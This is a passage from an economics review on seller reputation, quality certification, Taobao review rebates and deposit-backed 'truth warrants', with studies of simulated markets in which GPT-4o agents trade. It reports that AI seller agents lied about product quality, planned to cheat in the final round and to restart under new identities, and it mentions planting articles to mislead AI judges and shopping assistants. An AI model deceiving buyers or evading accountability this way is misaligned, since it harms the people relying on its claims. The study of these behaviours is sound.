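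*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) compares about 400 product categories in which the share of sellers with a badge fell by different amounts. More very good and very bad sellers entered the categories where it fell most. Good newcomers gained because the badge was now a stronger sign of quality. Bad newcomers gained because the sellers who had lost their badges were better than the other unbadged sellers, so buyers expected more from unbadged sellers as a whole and paid them higher prices.

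Among established sellers, only those who lost the badge and regained it within three months clearly improved their service. Sellers who lost the badge received lower prices. By a rough calculation, buyers were about 2 percent better off. In an earlier version, *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (2019), a 10 percent larger drop in the share of badged sellers brought 3 percent more new sellers. That effect faded after six months, but newcomers' average quality stayed higher.

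Sellers could buy TRUSTe's seal, but they had to earn the badge through past sales, all of which eBay could observe. This makes the badge less useful to a new seller, who has no past sales to show. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) found that on eBay's British site the badge helped sellers with short records more than those with long ones, and helped most in categories where few other sellers had it.

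Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that paid grading can help new sellers build a reputation, since anyone with a good card can use it. In an extension of their model, reputation rises with each sale of a good card and falls with each lie. Without certification, a seller of $50 cards whose reputation is below 0.2 lies so often that the reputation falls to zero. If certification costs $20, the same seller pays for grades on the good cards and makes no claims about the bad ones, so the reputation grows until buyers believe the seller's own claims. This works only if the fee is less than half the value of the card. Kido and Ohtsubo had no histories of individual sellers, so they could not test whether real sellers build reputations this way.

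### Sellers reached through an assistant

No study seems to have tested this division between reputation and inspection on sellers whom buyers find through an AI assistant. In the model, it depends on sellers keeping the same identity, buyers finding out when a claim is false, and nobody being able to fool the grader.

Identity is probably the weakest of these. eBay shows a seller's record on each listing, but an assistant may repeat a claim from a web page without mentioning who made it or how long they have been in business. The buyer then relies on the assistant's reputation, which the seller does not lose by lying. Sellers can also abandon a website and open another. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) uses a model based on eBay data to estimate that it takes 25 transactions to tell a good seller from a bad one with more than 95 percent accuracy. A fake shop that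 takes payments for a few weeks and disappears may never build a long enough record for buyers to judge it.

Whether buyers find out that a seller lied depends mostly on the product. A card buyer can pay to have the card graded, but the buyer of a credence good may never know. If only one lie in ten damages the seller's reputation, the $57 limit falls to less than $6. Even a buyer who notices the lie may have nowhere useful to complain, unless the assistant's company handles the payment and records disputes, as eBay does.

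Inspection carries over best to markets where AI assistants make recommendations. The companies that grade baseball cards seal each card in a plastic case that is very hard to reopen without leaving traces, and anyone can look up its serial number on the grader's website. An assistant could look up the number for every card it recommends. But if it only reads "PSA 10" in the listing, the grade is no more reliable than the seller's own claim. The grader also has to stay strict, even though sellers pay it. When Jin and Kato did their study, the fee did not depend on the grade. Grading services now charge more for more valuable cards, so they could gain a little from giving generous grades, which raise a card's value.

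Neither reputation nor inspection helps a new seller of cheap goods. With a $20 fee, certification is never worthwhile for an item worth less than about $29, and buyers have no reason to believe the claims of a seller with almost no reputation. A good item then sells for the average value of good and bad items, which is $6 if the good one is worth $20. The model ignores production costs, so no seller leaves the market. The owner of a Pokémon card may accept $6 because the card already exists, but a manufacturer who has to spend $14 to make the item would have to stop selling it.

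Manufacturers can spread the cost of inspection, though, because one test can cover a whole product line. A $20,000 test of a product that sells 10,000 units costs $2 per unit, which makes certification worthwhile for anything worth more than about $3. The inspector then has to make sure that later units are as good as the ones it tested, a problem that card graders avoid by certifying each card individually.

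## Sellers who stake money on their claims

A new seller of cheap goods has no ratings and can't afford an inspection, but may be able to stake some money on a claim. The stake signals honesty if a liar can expect to lose more of it than an honest seller can. The Chinese shopping site Taobao set up one such scheme in 2012, and researchers have since tested another with human and AI traders.

### Paying for reviews that might be bad

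In March 2012, Taobao began letting sellers offer buyers a small rebate for reviewing an item. According to Li, Tadelis and Zhou's *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (2016), the seller chose the rebate, in cash or as a coupon, and deposited money that Taobao froze until the offer ended. Software then judged how informative each review was, using criteria such as its length and whether it mentioned the item's main features. Taobao paid for informative reviews whether they were favorable or not, and the seller could not block the payment.

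In the starting example, no flat fee could separate good sellers from bad ones, because bad sellers gain more by being believed. The rebate costs every seller about the same, but it buys honest reviews, which help good sellers and hurt bad ones. Suppose a favorable review brings a seller 5 yuan in later profit, an unfavorable one costs 5 yuan, and the rebate is 1 yuan. A seller who satisfies nine buyers in ten gains 3 yuan per review on average, while one who satisfies four in ten loses 2 yuan. A bad seller who plans to disappear before the reviews arrive could still profit by offering rebates.

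Li and colleagues studied 12,857 randomly chosen sellers of phones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans over six months. About 61 percent of them offered a rebate at least once. The odds that a seller offered a rebate on a given item rose by 4 percent when the seller's share of positive ratings that month was one percentage point higher. The odds fell by 16 percent when the seller moved up one grade on Taobao's 20-grade rating scale, presumably because established sellers need new reviews less.

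The economist Kominers used this second finding to answer the worry that paid reviews would favor rich, established merchants. But the finding describes how each seller's behavior changed over time. When Li and colleagues compared different sellers, those with higher grades used rebates slightly more often, perhaps because they knew Taobao's tools better.

An item's sales were nearly 30 percent higher in months when it carried a rebate. The version published in a journal, *Buying reputation as a signal of quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2020), puts the increase at 36 percent. The discount alone can hardly explain the increase, because the average cash rebate was 1.4 yuan, about 2 percent of the median price, while the 2016 estimates imply that a seller would have had to cut prices by about 9 percent to get the same effect. Ratings without a comment, which could not earn a rebate, rose by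 14 percent, so the offer seems to have attracted buyers who did not want the money. Phones and jeans gained the most, while memory cards gained almost nothing.

These rebates differ from the payments Amazon sellers make through Facebook groups, which are only for five-star reviews. For a given item, the share of positive ratings hardly changed when the seller offered a rebate, but about 99 percent of ratings were positive anyway, which left little room for an increase. With so many positive ratings, they are also a crude measure of which sellers were good. Li had proposed the scheme to Alibaba, which owns Taobao and supplied the data.

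Payment can make buyers more lenient even when the seller doesn't ask for praise. *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* (Cabral and Li, 2015) reports an experiment on eBay in which a rebate made buyers less likely to leave negative feedback after slow shipping. The seller promised the rebate but eBay did not enforce payment, so buyers may have feared losing the money if they complained. Taobao's guarantee removed that fear. But Taobao's software dates from a time when it took some effort to write a long review that covered every feature, and an AI model can now write one in seconds.

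### How a truth warrant works

A rebate puts a seller's reputation at risk, but the seller loses little if the reviews arrive after the sales. Marshall Van Alstyne, a professor at Boston University, proposed a more direct penalty called a truth warrant, originally as a remedy for misinformation. For a product, it works as follows:

1. The seller makes a claim and deposits money with the platform, which marks the listing as warranted.
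2. The buyer pays, receives the product and finds out how good it is.
3. A buyer who thinks the claim was false can pay a fee to challenge it.
4. Someone judges the challenge. If the claim was false, the buyer gets the deposit. Otherwise the seller gets it back.

A warrant, unlike the refund guarantee in the first worked example, still works if the seller closes the shop, because the platform already holds the money. In that example, a bad seller gains 80 by lying but loses a deposit of 90 if the buyer challenges. A good seller gains 30 by being believed and only loses the use of the deposit for a while, which costs about 0.90 if the platform holds it for 30 days and the seller borrows at 12 percent a year.

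### One honest sale and one lie

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market in which AI agents are both sellers and buyers. Sellers choose whether to make a good or a bad product, which quality to advertise, and whether to warrant the claim. The platform sets the prices. For each item sold,

seller's profit = price of the advertised quality − cost of the actual quality − deposit lost

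buyer's payoff = value of the actual quality − price of the advertised quality + deposit won − challenge fee.

The deposit and the fee matter only if a challenge succeeds. A good product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A bad one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The deposit for claiming good quality is $8, and the fee for a challenge is $1.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's payoff |
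|---|---|---|
| Good product, honest claim | 8 − 4 = $4 | 12 − 8 = $4 |
| Bad product, honest claim | 3 − 2 = $1 | 4 − 3 = $1 |
| Bad product sold as good, no warrant | 8 − 2 = $6 | 4 − 8 = −$4 |
| Bad product sold as good, warrant challenged | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 | 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = $3 |

Without a warrant, lying is the most profitable choice. With one, a lie earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, where p is the chance that the buyer challenges it. This is less than the $4 profit from an honest sale once p exceeds 25 percent. But a seller's budget of $18 a round pays for nine bad products or only four good ones. If deposits do not come out of that budget, nine warranted lies earn 54 − 72p dollars on average and four honest sales earn $16, so lying remains more profitable until buyers challenge about 53 percent of lies.

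### What the AI traders did

Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, and in half the markets sellers could also offer warrants. The researchers ran each version five times. The table shows average totals per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' payoff | $776 | $1,485 |
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
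| Bad products sold as good | 46 | 14 |

About 13 percent of sales involved lies when the market had only ratings, compared with about 3 percent when it had warrants. Buyers and sellers were both better off with warrants, mainly because sellers made more good products.

The totals also suggest that buyers hardly ever won a deposit. The seller and buyer gain equally from an honest sale, but an unpunished lie leaves the seller $10 ahead. In the markets with warrants, sellers earned $140 more than buyers, which is what 14 unpunished lies would produce. Unless the totals leave out the deposits, either the liars did not warrant their claims or buyers did not challenge them.

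It is not obvious why lying fell at all if the liars left off the warrant. In theory, omitting it would gain a liar nothing, because buyers would refuse any product advertised as good without one. But the simulated buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, so a seller could have lied without a warrant every time and kept the full $6. The drop in lying therefore probably reflects how GPT-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model that played every trader, reacted to the market's rules, not what those rules made profitable. The buyers' excess money also makes the comparison unfair to ratings, since a seller with terrible ratings still sold everything.

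The results of such simulations depend strongly on the AI model used, as the restrained and unrestrained sellers in the tool market showed. No published study seems to have repeated this simulation with newer models. *LLM eBay* (2026) simulates a market for specialized AI models in which the platform checks sellers' claims and scores them. The researchers decided in advance that 40 percent of its 50 sellers would misreport, so it does not test how an AI seller responds to a penalty.

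### The last round

In the last round of a game, a bad rating can't hurt a seller's future sales, so selfish sellers cheat. If everyone expects this, sellers have no reason to protect their reputation in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. When the researchers asked the AI sellers about their plans, every seller in the markets that had only ratings planned to exploit the end of the game, and about 63 percent showed an intention to start again under a new identity to get rid of bad ratings.

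A false warrant costs the seller money in the same round, no matter how many rounds remain. The researchers therefore expected warrants to work until the end, and they did. With ratings only, the number of good products ranged from 13 to 26 per round and dropped in the later rounds. With warrants, it stayed between 32 and 38 and did not fall at the end. On a real site, warrants would help against sellers who cheat just before they leave, like those Cabral and Hortaçsu found on eBay, as long as the platform keeps the deposit until buyers have had time to discover a lie.

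### Sellers in financial trouble

The researchers also sent sellers messages about rising platform fees, a price war or a debt crisis. With ratings only, sellers told between 7 and 10 lies per run on average, depending on the message. With warrants, they told none under rising fees and one under a debt crisis. In the price war they still told 8, close to the 10 they told without warrants. The researchers think warrants protect less when competition reduces the profit from honest sales. Even so, sellers and buyers both earned more with warrants under all three pressures.

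Oddly, sellers in markets with only ratings lied far less under pressure than in the first test, where they lied 46 times per run. The markets under pressure also let sellers talk to each other, which the first test did not, so the drop can't be attributed to pressure alone. With five runs per version and large differences between runs, small gaps such as eight lies versus ten mean little.

### Human buyers

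In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) put 250 people in a market with AI sellers. The sellers deceived buyers when ratings were the only check on them, and did so less when they staked money on their claims. The TruthMarketTwin researchers, who include Mehta, report that these stakes, called warrants, also raised honest sellers' profits.

A working paper from the same group, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), gives more detail about an experiment that also had 250 participants and a similar number of sales rounds. If it is the same experiment, the sellers were seven bots with fixed strategies, so they could not choose whether to lie. One was always honest, one always cheated, and another sold good products for two rounds and then cheated until it made a sale. The experiment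 would then show how people react to warrants, but not whether warrants make AI sellers more honest.

Each round, a buyer saw seven products and could buy up to three. A good product was worth 14 and a bad one 6. Products cost 10 without a warrant and 12 with one, and a buyer who won a challenge received the deposit. A buyer therefore gained 4 from a good unwarranted product and lost 4 on a bad one, but gained 2 from a warranted product either way. A buyer who didn't mind risk should have paid for the warrant if more than one in four unwarranted claims was false.

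In markets without warrants, a typical product sold 0.37 units per round and made its first sale in round 5.1 on average. Where sellers could offer warrants, a warranted product sold 0.49 units and made its first sale in round 3.2. This supports the idea that a warrant can replace a missing track record. But products without a warrant sold only 0.19 units and waited until round 6.6, which means much of the gain came from taking sales from these products.

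Buyers ended up worse off with warrants, and total sales fell by 11.4 percent. The researchers mainly blame their own design, which made warranted products more expensive without giving buyers more money. Some buyers also challenged true claims in the hope of winning the deposit, and lost the fee. The researchers report that false claims became less common, but as of the April 2025 draft they had not yet tested whether that drop could be due to chance.

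### Claims that nobody can check

In both experiments, buyers learned the true quality automatically after each purchase. Buyers of a credence good would never learn it that way, and few would challenge a seller's claim. In the first worked example, the deposit has to exceed 80 divided by the chance of a challenge. If one deceived buyer in ten challenges, the deposit must be more than 800, which costs a good seller about 8 per sale in interest. If only one in forty does, the deposit must be more than 3,200, which costs about 32 per sale. A good seller gains only 30 by being believed, so honest sellers would stop offering warrants.

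*Truth Bounties*, by the law professors Arbel and Gilbert, proposes letting anyone claim the deposit, not just the people the claim misled. A laboratory or a rival could then buy a supplement, test it and collect the money if the label was wrong. This would cover some credence goods, such as food sold as organic, if a test can detect the lie. It would not help a patient who wants to know whether an operation was necessary, because an outsider can't easily check that either.

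Other claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Harper and Bambauer (2026) point out in *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* that cancer deaths are rising, but not after adjusting for the population's age. A seller could warrant that a vacuum cleaner has the strongest motor in its class without mentioning that it breaks after a year. The chatbots that steered people toward sponsored books rarely made outright false claims, so a deposit on each statement would have done little to restrain them.

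### Bad challenges and fallible judges

A challenge fee discourages buyers from disputing true claims, but a high fee also discourages honest complaints. Harper and Bambauer (2026) report in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* that Arbel and Gilbert suggest a fee of less than 10 percent of the deposit, with a minimum amount.

The right fee also depends on how often the judge makes mistakes. Neither experiment tested this, because both assumed a perfect judge. Suppose the deposit is 90, the fee is 5, and the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in ten. A buyer who challenges a true claim then wins 9 on average for a fee of 5, so buyers gain by challenging every claim. An honest seller loses an average of 9 per sale, ten times the interest on the deposit. To prevent this, the fee must be higher than the judge's error rate times the deposit, which in this example means more than 10 percent of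 the deposit.

Good judges are expensive. Harper and Bambauer note that retired judges would be credible but costly, that many people distrust experts, and that anyone with the power to decide becomes a target for pressure. SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media* describes a company called Objection that charges at least $2,000 to bring a disputed media claim before an AI tribunal, which is too much for a dispute over a $24 kitchen gadget. Juries of users, which the Chinese delivery service Meituan uses for complaints, would be cheaper. An AI judge could also be cheap, but if it searched the web for evidence, a seller could mislead it with planted articles, just as a seller could mislead a shopping assistant.

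Product claims should still be easier to judge than news, because many are about things people can measure. Someone can settle a dispute about battery life by timing the battery, and the test costs little compared with the deposit on an expensive phone.

### Who can afford a deposit

If the platform holds deposits for 30 days, a seller who makes 1,000 sales a month with a deposit of 90 on each has 90,000 tied up at any time. A longer period gives buyers more time to find defects but costs the seller more. Harper and Bambauer quote Arbel and Gilbert's example of a one-year limit for challenges to online articles. At 12 percent interest, a deposit of 90 held for a year would cost the seller 10.80 per sale, more than a third of what a good seller in the example gains.

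If deposits came out of a seller's $18 budget in the simulation, the seller could afford to make and warrant only one good product, for $12. Spending the other $6 on three honestly described bad products would bring the total profit to $7. Spending the whole budget on nine bad products, also honestly described, would bring a profit of $9, so a seller with little capital would earn more by making only bad products. The sellers in the simulation made more than three good products each per round, so they either did not pay deposits out of their budgets or sold most good products without a warrant.

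One reply is that a seller gets the deposit back and can use it again, while an advertising or inspection fee is gone. A platform could make this cheaper by letting one deposit cover many sales, but a seller could then lie to hundreds of buyers before the first challenge and lose only that deposit. In the experiment with human buyers, unwarranted products sold about half as well as products in the market without warrants, which suggests that a seller who can't afford any deposit would be worse off than if warrants did not exist.

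### Warrants and shopping assistants

A warrant, which is money a seller stakes on a claim, would restrain sellers who manipulate AI assistants only if the assistants took it into account. The insider who invented the Apollo-9 tracker would not have staked money on it, and the chatbots would have recommended it anyway unless they gave less weight to claims without a deposit. The chatbots would also have to check with the platform that the deposit exists, because anyone can write "warranted" on a web page. Harper and Bambauer add that people may find a false claim more believable when it carries a warrant, at least until somebody challenges it.

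AI buyers could make warrants more effective. People often don't bother to dispute a small purchase, but a shopping agent could file a challenge whenever a product failed to match its description. The more lies buyers challenge, the smaller the deposit needs to be, which would help sellers with little capital.

### Proving how an AI seller sets its price

A seller can also commit to how its AI will behave. In Erlei's experiment, the researcher guaranteed that the objective shown to customers was the AI's real one. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a market where sellers can provide such proof themselves. An AI seller estimates what a product is worth to a particular buyer and sets a price by a fixed rule. The buyer's AI then decides whether to accept.

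Xie distinguishes two kinds of proof, or attestation. One confirms what information the seller's AI had when it made the offer, which can justify a high price. The other confirms that the AI followed the rule the seller committed to, which rules out a secret attempt to charge the buyer as much as possible.

A rule that both sides consider fair can still prevent a sale if their AIs value the product differently. Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer 20 percent of the product's value, and the buyer insists on 20 percent. If the seller's AI estimates that the product is worth 100 to the buyer, the seller charges 80. If the buyer's AI estimates that it is worth 90, the buyer will pay at most 72, and they don't trade. Proof that the seller followed its rule does not show which estimate is right.

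Xie's paper is a theoretical model, with no experiment to show how real agents would use such proofs. The proofs also would not reveal a bad product, because an AI seller can follow its pricing rule exactly while relying on a false description of what it sells.
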